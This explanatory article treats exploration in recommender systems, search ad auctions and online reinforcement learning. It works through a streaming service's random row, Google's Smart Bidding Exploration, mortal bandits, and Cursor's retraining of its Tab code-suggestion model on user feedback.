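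*NEXT* (2026) describes a system that applies the idea on another short-video platform, with about 100 million users. The system uses a model of images and text to suggest what someone might watch next. Over several weeks, it raised watch time by 0.53 percent and the number of distinct videos people saw by 0.51 percent. Standard tests on past data had been a poor guide, because they reward a system for predicting what people already watched and penalize good suggestions that nobody had made before. A live test avoids that problem, but if it splits only the users into groups, and not the videos, it still misses the value of newly discovered videos to everyone else.

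## A streaming television service: placing exploration where it costs least

A service that reserves places for exploratory items has to decide where on the screen to put them. This matters especially on television, where people browse with a remote control, rarely search, and rely on the few rows of the home page they can see. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes how an unnamed streaming service with over 100 million monthly users chose where to put a row of random titles.

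### Measuring each row

The home page is a stack of rows, each a list of titles. Chen and Hegde measured each row's reach and engagement contribution. Reach is the share of sessions in which the row appears on screen, scaled so that the top row has a reach of 100 percent. Engagement contribution is the row's share of the home page's total engagement. They chose a position for exploration that viewers reach in about 10 percent of sessions and that supplies about 1 percent of engagement.

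Reach determines how much data the row can collect, and the engagement contribution indicates how much viewing is at risk. Suppose 1,000 sessions produce 1,000 hours of viewing. The chosen position appears in 100 of those sessions and supplies 10 hours. If the service filled it with titles nobody watched, it would lose up to 10 hours, or 0.1 hours per session in which the row appeared. A top row that appeared in every session and supplied 200 hours would put 0.2 hours at risk per session. A row much further down might put less viewing at risk, but too few people would see it.

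Ten percent is plenty for this service. If each of its 100 million users opens the home page at least once a month, the row appears in at least 10 million sessions a month. With five titles shown each time from a pool of 5,000, every title would get at least 10,000 showings a month.

The 1 percent figure is only a rough estimate of the loss from exploration. It may be too high, because someone who finds nothing in the row may watch a title from another row. It could also be too low, because it doesn't count people who get annoyed and use the service less.

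The position is the same for everyone, so the amount of exploration doesn't decrease as the system learns. The row resembles Yahoo's random bucket in this respect. A separate "explore" tab would be less intrusive, but it would collect data mainly from people already looking for something new.

### Filtering first, then drawing at random

The service calls the row "Something Completely Different." It selects a pool of good-quality titles with no known policy problems, then fills the row by drawing from the pool uniformly at random, without personalization. If the row had 20 places and the pool 2,000 titles, each title would have a 1 percent chance of appearing in the row. Because the draw is uniform, these probabilities can be calculated exactly, as off-policy evaluation requires.

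Other platforms also filter out videos before exploring, so that exploration shows people fewer bad ones. The Chinese video app Kuaishou removed advertisements and other spam before showing people random videos (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service, excludes creators who post "watchbait" or whose videos got little engagement during earlier exploration (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023, *PIE*).

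The drawback is that the system learns nothing about the titles it filters out, so under drift the pool itself needs regular review.

The service also A/B tests every placement of the row before launch. The row can stay only if engagement does not fall significantly and viewers' responses to it are neutral or positive. Otherwise, the service moves or removes it.

### Testing two placements

Chen and Hegde compared the separate row with a more common approach, mixing random titles into the personalized "Recommended for You" row. They designed the mixture to put the same 1 percent of engagement at risk. For example, if the personalized row supplies 20 percent of engagement, random titles should make up 5 percent of the row, or 1 percent of total engagement. The system inserted the random titles at random positions, which made the row slightly longer. A control group saw the standard home page.

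The table shows the results. The last column is calculated from the p-values.

| Placement | Change in engagement | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random row | +0.28% | 0.062 | −0.01% to +0.57% |
| Random titles in the personalized row | −0.13% | 0.431 | −0.45% to +0.19% |

The calculation uses a formula from Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a p value*:

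$$z = -0.862 + \sqrt{0.743 - 2.404 \ln p}.$$

The standard error is the measured change divided by $z$, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the change. For the separate row, $z$ is 1.86 and the standard error is 0.15 percentage points.

Neither result is statistically significant, but inserting random titles could still have reduced engagement by as much as 0.45 percent, almost half of the amount at risk. If the true loss was 0.13 percent, a trial of this precision would show a significant fall only about one time in eight.

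Both placements would pass the service's rule on engagement, but the rule has a weakness: the less data a test has, the easier it is to find "no significant fall." *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a stricter test that Spotify uses for its most closely guarded measures. A change passes only if the data show that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 0.25 percent and a 5 percent error rate, the separate row would pass, but the inserted titles would fail because losses of up to about 0.4 percent remain plausible.

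The separate row therefore probably did little harm, but the trial doesn't show whether choosing its titles at random made it less effective, because the control group had no special row in that position. To find out, the service would have to compare the random row with one in the same place that showed its best personalized recommendations. The random row might do worse than the personalized one even if it does better than the standard page.

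The gain of 0.28 percent may also be partly luck or curiosity about a new feature. If it came only from the tenth of sessions in which people saw the row, and those sessions were otherwise typical, viewing in them must have risen by about 2.8 percent, which is a lot for one row near the bottom of the page. The trial also doesn't measure the long-term benefit of a larger catalog, the subject of *Long-Term Value of Exploration*.

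The evidence that the separate row is better than insertion is stronger than the evidence that either differs from the standard page. Chen and Hegde do not report this comparison, but the two results are 0.41 percentage points apart. A gap this large would have a p-value of about 0.01 if the three groups were the same size, or about 0.06 if the control group was much larger than the other two.

### How much randomness people tolerate

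People may mind random titles more in a row that is supposed to match their tastes. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from a fictional streaming service. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel recommended five more based on what they had saved. The researchers replaced between zero and five of these recommendations with random films, giving six conditions, from no exploration to 100 percent. They chose the replacements completely at random to measure the worst harm exploration could do.

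Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an article about the study, reports that one or two random films out of five had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. Once the number of random films passed a fairly sharp threshold, ratings fell significantly. People also interacted much less with the recommendations when many were random, so adding more exploration can reduce how much the system learns from each recommendation.

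It would be risky to conclude that a real service can make 40 percent of its recommendations random. If the participants were divided equally among the six conditions, each condition had about 100 people. A comparison between two groups of that size can easily miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The participants also had to choose a film, while a television viewer can turn the service off. A trial on a large platform can detect much smaller effects, and a loss of even a few tenths of a percent matters there.

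Users also differ in ways that an average threshold doesn't show. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) estimates from past film ratings that users with short histories stop benefiting from exploration at fairly low levels, while users with longer histories vary more and often tolerate more. New users may therefore be the easiest to put off with exploration, even though the system has the most to learn about them.

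Putting random films in a list of their own may make them more acceptable. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, had 94 people use two versions of a film site. One had two lists of recommendations in which 40 percent of the films were random. The other had one fully personalized list and one labeled "Random movies." People interacted with an average of 1.71 random films in the labeled version and 0.97 in the mixed version, and rated their satisfaction at 3.30 and 3.01 out of 4, respectively. The labeled version probably showed more random films, since one of its two lists was entirely random, but that would explain only about a 25 percent increase in interactions with them, and the actual increase was 76 percent.

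A label helps only if people notice it. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analyzed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films from a page like Netflix's. Participants looked at the first film in the top row on 91 percent of screens, but at the heading above it on only 26 percent. Some viewers may therefore miss the random row's label and see the row as another set of poor recommendations.

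### Using the random data in the main recommender

The service used the row's data to build a new source of recommendations. For every pair of titles A and B, the system adds up the engagement with B of people who watched A and later watched B from the random row. After adjusting these totals and dropping pairs with too little data, it stores the results in a table. When someone opens the home page, the system looks up the titles they watched recently and adds the strongest matches to the candidates for recommendation.

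Suppose fans of a detective series often watch a baking contest. In ordinary logs, this might only mean that the old recommender kept showing it to them. In the random row, the contest is no more likely to appear than any other title in the pool, so frequent viewing there is better evidence that they like it.

Adding this source raised engagement by 0.94 percent (p < 0.001). *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment in which a better recommender raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent. The two services may measure engagement differently, but 0.94 percent is a substantial gain, nearly as large as the 1 percent of engagement that the random row put at risk.

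However, the control group had no additional source of candidates. Some of the gain could have come from the new method of matching titles, which might also have worked with ordinary viewing data. A third group using the same method with the same amount of ordinary viewing data would have separated the two effects.

Mahajan and colleagues ran a trial of this kind on Facebook Watch. They trained two versions of the recommender on equal amounts of data, one with data from exploration and one without. They also varied whether people saw exploratory videos, which made up about 6 percent of what they were shown. This gave four groups:

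| People see exploratory videos | Recommender learns from exploration | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Baseline |
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

Showing exploratory videos caused a measurable loss, and learning from them produced a measurable gain that offset about half of it. The group with both exploration and learning also formed 3.5 percent more strong connections with creators, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator within a set period. Mahajan and colleagues found that such connections were associated with higher engagement later, but a four-week trial can't establish that the gains from exploration would eventually make up for the loss.

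The benefit on the television service may also be temporary unless the service keeps the row, because the table of matches becomes outdated and has no entries for new titles until the row has shown them. Chen and Hegde do not report whether the gain lasted.

### Who supplies the data

The random draw gives every title in the pool an equal chance of appearing in the row, but only viewers who scroll that far see it. Chen and Hegde see scrolling as a sign that viewers have lost interest in the top recommendations and are more open to something new. That makes these viewers unrepresentative, although Chen and Hegde call the row's data unbiased.

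Because people who scroll down to the row may differ from other viewers, its data can make the wrong title look better. Suppose 4 percent of people who reach the row would watch a foreign drama, compared with 1 percent of everyone else, and 2 percent of both groups would watch a sitcom. In the row's data, the drama does twice as well as the sitcom. But if only a tenth of sessions reach the row, the drama's average across all sessions would be 1.3 percent, so the sitcom would be the better choice for the top of the page. Giving more weight to deep scrollers who resemble other viewers could correct part of this error, but not for kinds of people who never reach the row.

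Eye-tracking research supports the idea that deep scrollers have already rejected other options. In *Riding the Carousel*, de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025) found that people mostly worked down the page one row at a time. From the middle rows, they moved to a neighboring row about ten times as often as they skipped one. Participants used desktop computers, so behavior with a television remote may differ.

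The row's position also affects the data. In the experiment that Kang and colleagues analyzed, the order of the rows was random, so the films in each row should have been equally attractive on average. Yet people who looked at the second film in the top row clicked it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent in the sixth row. The gap was similar for the third film, but there was no significant difference for the other three visible positions. Participants chose only one film per screen, so some may have found one before they reached the sixth row. Data from a low row may therefore underestimate how well a title would do near the top, although comparisons between titles in the row remain fair for the people who see it.

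Kuaishou avoided the problem of scroll depth by replacing randomly chosen items in people's ordinary recommendations with random videos. But its published dataset probably overrepresents heavy users, because Gao and colleagues kept only people who had seen at least ten random videos in about two weeks. This reduced the sample from over 200,000 users to 27,285.

Chen and Hegde also report that popularity was much more evenly spread in the random row than on the home page as a whole. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every title is equally popular and approaches 1 when a single title gets all the attention. Among the top 500 titles, it was 0.203 in the random row and 0.494 on the home page. The coefficient would be about 0.2 if half of the titles received 70 percent of the viewing, and about 0.5 if a quarter received 75 percent.

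Much of this difference follows from the design. If a home page shows half its titles three times as often as the other half, and all are equally appealing, the Gini coefficient will be 0.25. Showing all the titles equally often reduces it to zero without changing what people like. The filter probably narrows the differences further by removing weak titles.

A better test would measure what people watch when the recommender chooses the titles. In the Netflix experiment, the better recommender increased the number of distinct titles played by 1.2 percent. The television service could similarly check whether viewing in its ordinary rows became less concentrated once the main recommender began using the random data.

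## Google Ads: exploration paid for by the advertiser

The television service itself lost whatever viewing its random row displaced. In search advertising, the advertiser can pay for exploration. Companies buy advertising on Google's search pages through Google Ads, which since May 2025 has offered a setting called Smart Bidding Exploration. An advertiser who turns it on accepts a lower return on its spending while Google's system bids on searches with little or no record of success. Without such a setting, those searches can remain untested indefinitely because of how ad auctions work.

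### Ranking by bid and predicted clicks

Search engines usually charge advertisers only for clicks, so a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns them nothing. The standard auction therefore ranks ads by the bid $b$ multiplied by the estimated click rate $\hat\lambda$. As Li, Mahdian and McAfee explain in *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions*, the ad in place $i$ pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place:

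$$p_i = \frac{\hat\lambda_{i+1}\, b_{i+1}}{\hat\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose two advertisers each bid €1 per click for a single space. The established ad has an estimated click rate of 5 percent and the newcomer 4 percent, so the established ad wins and pays €0.80 per click. If the newcomer's estimate comes from 4 clicks in 100 displays, its true rate could easily be 6 percent. But the newcomer's ad no longer appears, so, as in any greedy system, the system gets no new data to correct its estimate.

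Li and colleagues found this problem in a simulation based on real Yahoo searches. When each search had room for only five ads, the same ads kept winning the spaces from very early on, and others with high true click rates were never shown.

Advertisers have the same problem with searches. Google's Smart Bidding sets a bid for each auction by predicting the chance of a conversion (a sale or another result the advertiser wants). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Smart Bidding*, gives the example of an advertiser willing to pay €50 per conversion. That advertiser can bid about €2 for a click with a predicted conversion rate of 4 percent, but only 50 cents if the predicted rate is 1 percent. If a 50-cent bid never wins the auction for a particular search, the advertiser never finds out whether the 1 percent prediction was right. The advertising agency PMG, in *Google Launches Smart Bidding Exploration*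 (2025), calls this a self-fulfilling cycle.

### Ads that expire

Ad campaigns end and new ones begin, so testing every ad once would not solve the problem for long. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) models this turnover. In its model, each ad has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, and the system shows one ad per round. After each round, every ad has a probability $p$ of disappearing, so ads last $L = 1/p$ rounds on average. New ads replace the ones that disappear, and there are always some the system has not tried.

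In the simplest version, a single display reveals an ad's payoff. The best policy is then to try new ads until one has a payoff above some threshold $\mu$, and to show that ad until it expires. The average reward per round is

$$\Gamma(\mu) = \frac{E[X] + (1-F(\mu))(L-1)\,E[X \mid X \ge \mu]}{1 + (1-F(\mu))(L-1)},$$

where $X$ is the payoff of a new ad and $1-F(\mu)$ is the chance that it passes the threshold. The numerator is the expected reward from trying one new ad and keeping it if it passes. The denominator is the expected number of rounds this takes.

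Suppose all payoffs between 0 and 1 are equally likely and ads last 100 rounds on average. The best threshold is then 0.909. The system tries 11 new ads on average to find one that passes, shows that ad another 99 times on average, and starts again, so a tenth of all displays go to untested ads. The average reward is also 0.909, although a large pool nearly always contains an ad worth close to 1.

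In general, the best possible average for these payoffs is $1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, a loss of about $\sqrt{p}$ per round. If ads lasted 10,000 rounds instead of 100, the loss would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent, but no policy could eliminate it. Real clicks are random and provide much less information than this model assumes, so a real system cannot do better than this limit.

Searching is less rewarding when very good ads are rare. If only one ad in 100 is much better than the rest and ads last 100 rounds, a system that always searches until it finds the best one uses about half of its displays on the search.

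A system in this position should test each ad less thoroughly. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated 1,000 ads with lifetimes so short that showing them all equally often would give each one at most about 100 displays. A standard upper confidence bound method spent nearly all its time exploring and did about as badly as random choice. It did far better when restricted to a random subset of 4 to 40 ads.

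Two other methods did best. One dropped a new ad as soon as it could no longer pass its trial. The other explored more often when its current best ad had a low success rate, so exploration increased whenever a good ad expired. Both methods also did best when the simulation used the click rates of about 300 real shopping ads. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) adds a rule against exploring ads whose known end dates are near.

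### Adding the value of learning to a bid

An advertiser benefits when the auction learns that its ad is good, because the ad will then win more often. Li and colleagues show that in an auction without exploration, this gives the advertiser a reason to bid more than a click is worth. Its best bid is

$$b^* = v + \frac{\delta}{\hat\lambda}\,\Delta,$$

where $v$ is the value of a click, $\Delta$ is the expected gain in future profit from seeing the result of one more display, and $\delta$ is a discount for later profits.

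Suppose an ad has no history and its click rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the starting estimate is 50 percent. A click is worth €1, and the price of a display is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1. There are only two auctions, and profit in the second counts as much as profit in the first. If the ad doesn't appear in the first auction, its expected profit in the second is 12.5 cents. If it appears and gets a click, the estimate rises to two thirds and the expected profit to 22.2 cents. Without a click, they fall to one third and 5.6 cents. These two equally likely outcomes average 13.9 cents, which is 1.4 cents more than if the ad hadn't appeared. The information is therefore worth 1.4 cents per display, or 2.8 cents per expected click, so the advertiser should bid about €1.03 per click in the first auction.

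This extra amount shrinks quickly as data accumulate. For an ad with 5 clicks in 100 displays, it is less than a hundredth of a cent. Information that stays useful over many later auctions is worth more, however.

The search engine can also add the bonus itself. Li and colleagues propose ranking ads by

$$s_i = b_i\left(\hat\lambda_i + C\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i/n_i}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of displays, adjusted for their position on the page, and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. The bonus works much like the one in upper confidence bound methods. The winner pays the next ad's score divided by its own estimated click rate plus bonus.

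Suppose the established ad from the earlier example has 500 clicks in 10,000 displays, and $C$ is 1. The newcomer, with 4 clicks in 100, now scores 0.060 against 0.052, so it wins and its advertiser pays €0.87 per click. The search engine's expected revenue from the display falls from 4.0 cents to 3.5 cents, so this exploration costs it 0.5 cents.

If the newcomer has 12 clicks in 400 displays instead, the established ad still wins, so no exploration takes place. But its advertiser pays €0.74 per click instead of €0.60, because the bonus makes the newcomer a stronger rival.

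In the Yahoo simulations, such price increases outweighed the losses, and revenue was consistently higher with the bonus, even in the short term. Li and colleagues conclude that advertisers, rather than the seller, pay for the learning. But too large a bonus reduced the total value of the clicks advertisers received. The simulations also kept every bid fixed, but a real advertiser whose price rose by 23 percent might well bid less. The ads never expired and their click rates never drifted, so the results don't show how well the bonus would work with the turnover that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe.

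### A lower target in exchange for new searches

Smart Bidding Exploration lets the advertiser decide how much return to give up for exploration. It was designed for campaigns with a target return on ad spend (ROAS), the value of the resulting sales divided by the cost of the advertising. A target of 200 percent means €2 of sales for every €1 spent. Google's launch post, *Expand your universe of conversions with Smart Bidding Exploration* (2025), gives the example of a mortgage lender that already does well on searches such as "mortgage" and "home loan." With exploration, the lender could bid more often on "how to buy a home."

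The advertiser ticks a box and chooses a tolerance, which Google's *Best practices for Smart Bidding Exploration* puts at 5 to 30 percent. The tolerance is a share of the target, so in the example from Google's *Set up Smart Bidding Exploration*, a 10 percent tolerance lowers a 200 percent target to an effective 180 percent.

This target is an average, so the new searches can do much worse than 180 percent. Suppose a campaign spends €10,000. If 80 percent of the money still returns 200 percent, it brings €16,000 in sales, and the other €2,000 needs to bring only €2,000 to reach €18,000. In general, if the ordinary searches still meet a target $T$ and a share $x$ of spending goes to new ones, a tolerance of $\tau$ permits those new searches to return as little as

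$$T\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{x}\right).$$

| Share of spending on new searches | Lowest return permitted on them (200% target, 10% tolerance) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 133% |
| 50% | 160% |

Actual returns can be lower still, because the tolerance is an aim rather than a proved limit on loss. *Target ROAS tolerance* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's guidance that the actual return should be within about 15 percent of the effective target. In this example, the return could be as low as 153 percent, which is what the advertiser would get if nearly a quarter of all spending returned nothing.

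An advertiser could instead lower its own target to 180 percent. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions about Smart Bidding Exploration*, that generally raises all bids uniformly, while exploration raises them for particular kinds of search. Suppose a click on "how to buy a home" brings €1 in expected sales. A 200 percent target supports a bid of 50 cents, and a 180 percent target supports 56 cents. If winning takes 80 cents, both bids lose. But if the system concentrates the whole allowance on a fifth of the spending, it can accept a 100 percent return there and bid €1.

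Google does not explain in its help pages how the system chooses these searches. The system might favor searches whose value is uncertain, as Thompson sampling does, or bid more on searches that the campaign rarely wins.

Google recommends exploring for at least six weeks, plus one or two weeks for the system to adjust, and then deciding whether to continue. After an advertiser turns the setting off, Smart Bidding keeps using the data collected during the trial. Those data become outdated as demand shifts, so the advertiser may need to repeat the trial from time to time.

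### What the published figures leave open

At launch, Google reported that campaigns using the feature on average got 19 percent more conversions and got them from 18 percent more categories of search. The figures came from Google's internal data for March 11 to April 11, 2025, a shorter period than the six weeks it recommends to advertisers. Google did not report how spending or returns changed, or what it compared these campaigns with.

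The published averages are compatible with a return that fell by the full 10 percent or one that did not fall at all, and the difference matters a great deal to the advertiser. If the return fell by 10 percent and the average conversion was worth the same as before, 19 percent more conversions would have required 32 percent more spending. A campaign that had spent €10,000 to generate €20,000 of sales would now spend about €13,220 to generate €23,800. The extra €3,220 would have brought in €3,800, a return of 118 percent. An advertiser whose products cost more than about 15 percent of their price to supply would lose money on those extra sales, unless the new customers came back or the data improved later bids. If the return did not fall, the extra sales would be as profitable as the old ones.

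The increase in search categories is also hard to interpret, because 19 percent more conversions would probably come from more categories however the system obtained them. A useful trial would compare campaigns with the ordinary target, campaigns with a target 10 percent lower, and campaigns with exploration at a 10 percent tolerance.

In May 2026, Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* reported 27 percent more unique converting users in Search campaigns. In June, its *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* announced that Google was extending exploration to all Performance Max campaigns, which run across several Google channels, except those with a product feed. A beta test covers those campaigns and Shopping campaigns. The June announcement repeated the averages from spring 2025. PPC Land's *Google Ads gets promotion mode and a major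 bidding overhaul this August* (2026) points out that there were no published results for Shopping, where exploration might just show ads to people looking for something else.

The June announcement also introduced promotion mode, which lets advertisers schedule a different tolerance and extra budget for a sale or a holiday. More traffic means faster learning, but purchases during a flash sale may be a poor guide to purchases the following week.

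No independent test with published results had been found by late 2026. PMG recommends a controlled experiment but reports no results of its own. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Rolling Out Smart Bidding Exploration To Some Advertisers* (2025) repeats a claim of up to 20 percent more conversions at the same cost and reminds readers that the man who wrote it works for Google.

Advertisers can run their own experiments. Google advises splitting an established campaign in two, checking that the halves perform alike, and then turning on exploration in one half while changing nothing else. It suggests waiting for at least 50 conversions before judging, but that is far too few to confirm a gain of 19 percent. With 50 conversions in one half and 60 in the other, the standard error of the comparison is about 19 percent, as large as the gain. Detecting such a gain reliably takes roughly 500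 conversions in each half. Measuring the return takes even more conversions, because some orders are worth much more than others.

### Who pays and who gains

The advertiser pays for every exploratory click, and Google earns money whether or not the click leads to a sale. Google's net gain is smaller than the advertiser's extra spending, since some of those clicks would otherwise have gone to another paying advertiser. But when an ad fills a space that would have stayed empty, all of the spending is new revenue.

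Other advertisers can lose too. If the mortgage lender starts bidding on "how to buy a home" and wins, it displaces someone else's ad. If it comes second, it gets no clicks in that space but raises the winner's price, as happened to the established ad when its rival received a bonus.

Google may also learn from the results. According to Rijo, two Google product managers said in March 2026 that the bidding models train on conversion data from across an advertiser's account. One campaign's exploration can therefore help the advertiser's other campaigns. It is not publicly known whether such exploration also improves predictions for competitors. If it does, an advertiser has a reason to wait for others to explore first, and the leakage Su and colleagues found between test groups would occur between companies.

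Google's advice also makes it harder for advertisers to cap their losses. Google recommends against limited budgets, limits on individual bids, and raising the target to offset the tolerance, and the system stops exploring if the budget becomes a constraint. A plausible technical reason is that exploratory clicks would displace reliable ones under a tight budget. But the advice also favors higher spending, which earns Google money. Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration* names the variety of searches reached as the key measure of success, but this can increase while profit falls. Advertisers would do better to look at the profit on the extra spending alone.

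### Exploration by consent

Advertisers must opt in to this kind of exploration. They set the tolerance, can see the effective target in their reports, and can turn the setting off. None of the recommenders described so far gave users comparable control, though the television service did label its random row. Search engines can also explore without asking advertisers. The bonus proposed by Li and colleagues would apply to every ad in the auction. In *Maintaining Equilibria During Exploration in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Wortman, Vorobeychik and colleagues designed a scheme that keeps the existing ranking and pricing rules and has little effect on advertisers' incentives, but the search engine controls the rate of exploration.

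Advertisers can consent to exploration more easily than viewers can, because they can express its cost as a percentage of their return and check it afterward. Someone who gets a poor video recommendation loses a little time and can't tell whether the cause was exploration or a bad prediction. A video service could offer viewers a similar slider, but the exploration data would come only from people willing to experiment, which is also the drawback of a separate "explore" tab. Google's averages may have the same problem, since they describe campaigns whose owners chose to explore, and Google recommends the feature for established campaigns with ample budgets.

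The advertiser consents to an average return, not to the particular searches on which the system spends the money. If several campaigns share a bidding strategy, turning on exploration for that strategy applies it to all of them. The competitors whose prices rise and the people who see the ads have no say.

A Google Ads bidding change that began on August 17, 2026 affects campaigns that had been beating their targets because their budgets were limited. In PPC Land's example, a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion had been getting conversions for $5. Under the new system, its cost per conversion moves toward $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* gives predictability as the reason, and the change is not a form of exploration. But unlike Smart Bidding Exploration, which requires advertisers to opt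 in to a worse return, this change gives them one by default.

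## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on its users several times a day

The recommenders and ad systems described so far choose from a list of existing items, so Yahoo, for example, could count how often users had seen each article. A language model writes something new each time, which rules out such counts. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, has trained two language models on their users' reactions. Tab suggests edits while a programmer types. Composer is a coding agent, which takes a request in words and then reads files, changes code and runs commands by itself. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product has since been renamed Grok Build.

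### When to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that it was handling over 400 million requests a day. On each request it can show a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key, or show nothing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far contains too little information to predict what the programmer will do next.

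One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 a programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the resulting score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using a reward that in simplified form is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

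$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The average reward for making a suggestion is therefore positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. It is 0.15 at a 40 percent chance and −0.15 at a 10 percent chance. Rewards of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would lower the threshold to 10 percent. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab jumps to another place in the code to suggest more.

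### The policy gradient

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The model acts partly at random, and training then makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for an action (a particular suggestion, or silence), $R(s,a)$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model chooses it. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward $J$:

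$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

For each recorded action, the system computes the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results over all the records. With the simplified reward, an accepted suggestion pushes the weights toward suggesting the same thing in similar code, and a rejected one pushes them the other way, a third as strongly. Making no suggestion has a reward of 0, so it doesn't affect the weights.

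### Why a silent policy learns nothing

Suppose that in one kind of situation Tab has one suggestion to offer and shows it with probability $q$, which a single adjustable number controls through the usual S-shaped curve, $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The theorem then gives an average update to $\theta$ of

$$q(1-q)(p-0.25).$$

Suppose programmers have just started using a new library, and they accept only 10 percent of Tab's suggestions in code that uses it. Tab learns to stop making suggestions there. A few months later, people use the library in more predictable ways and would accept 60 percent of the same suggestions. Tab should start making them again, but how fast it learns to do so depends on how often it still tries one.

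| Probability of showing the suggestion | Suggestions per 10,000 requests | Average update per request |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.0875 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.0315 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0035 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of showing a suggestion is zero, the update is also zero, even if users would now accept the suggestion. Silence earns 0 whether the acceptance rate is 10 percent or 60 percent, so the log looks the same after the rate rises. This is the same problem as with the concert video that became popular after the service had stopped showing it.

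A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, but that doesn't guarantee useful data. Cursor displays a prediction only if the model is confident enough, and such a cutoff can reduce a small probability to zero. Even without a cutoff, rare situations produce little data. A situation that makes up a millionth of Tab's traffic comes up 400 times a day, so a 1 percent chance of making a suggestion yields about four suggestions a day.

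The trap is less complete than the formula implies, because Tab uses the same weights in all situations. If users start accepting more suggestions in similar code, Tab may also make more suggestions around the new library. But learning to stay silent where suggestions are bad can also make Tab silent where they would have been good. A more dependable remedy would be to show a suggestion in, say, 1 percent of the cases where Tab would otherwise stay silent. If users accepted 10 percent of these suggestions, this would reduce the average reward by 0.0015 per request. Yahoo's random bucket works similarly, but Cursor has not said whether Tab has anything like it.

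### Why each update needs new data

The formula averages over actions drawn from the policy being improved. After one update, the existing records come from the previous version. Suppose users reject long suggestions and the first update makes Tab's suggestions shorter. The old log still contains many rejected long suggestions, so training on it again would keep pushing for shorter ones even if the length were now right.

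Importance sampling can correct for this in principle. But a language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. Each token has a ratio of new to old probability, and the weight for a whole text is the product of these ratios. If the new version is 5 percent more likely to choose each token of a 100-token suggestion, that one record counts as about 130 records ($1.05^{100}$). A few such records would outweigh the rest.

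Jackson and colleagues therefore release each new version to users and collect new on-policy data. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

The frequent releases provide on-policy data, which Cursor would need even if its users never changed, because each update changes the policy and makes the old records unsuitable. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes considerable effort to keep the data close to on-policy even in simulated training, where the model learned from a prepared set of coding tasks with no users involved. This effort included replacing the model's weights in the middle of a task.

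Drift is a separate reason to keep training. In a fixed world, training and releases could stop once the policy stopped improving. With drift, they have to continue, though not necessarily at Cursor's pace. A company could follow slow changes in programmers' habits by retraining every month on logs from a policy that explored enough. Cursor's two-hour and five-hour cycles are therefore evidence of what the training method requires, but little evidence of how fast programmers' wishes change. On-policy data also don't guarantee exploration, because a policy that always does the same thing in a given situation produces on-policy data with no information about the alternatives.

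### What Tab gained

The retrained Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Even a perfect filter that removed 21 percent of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by only about 27 percent and left the number of accepted suggestions unchanged. So some of the remaining suggestions must have improved, or the new model must have made good suggestions in places where the old one made none.

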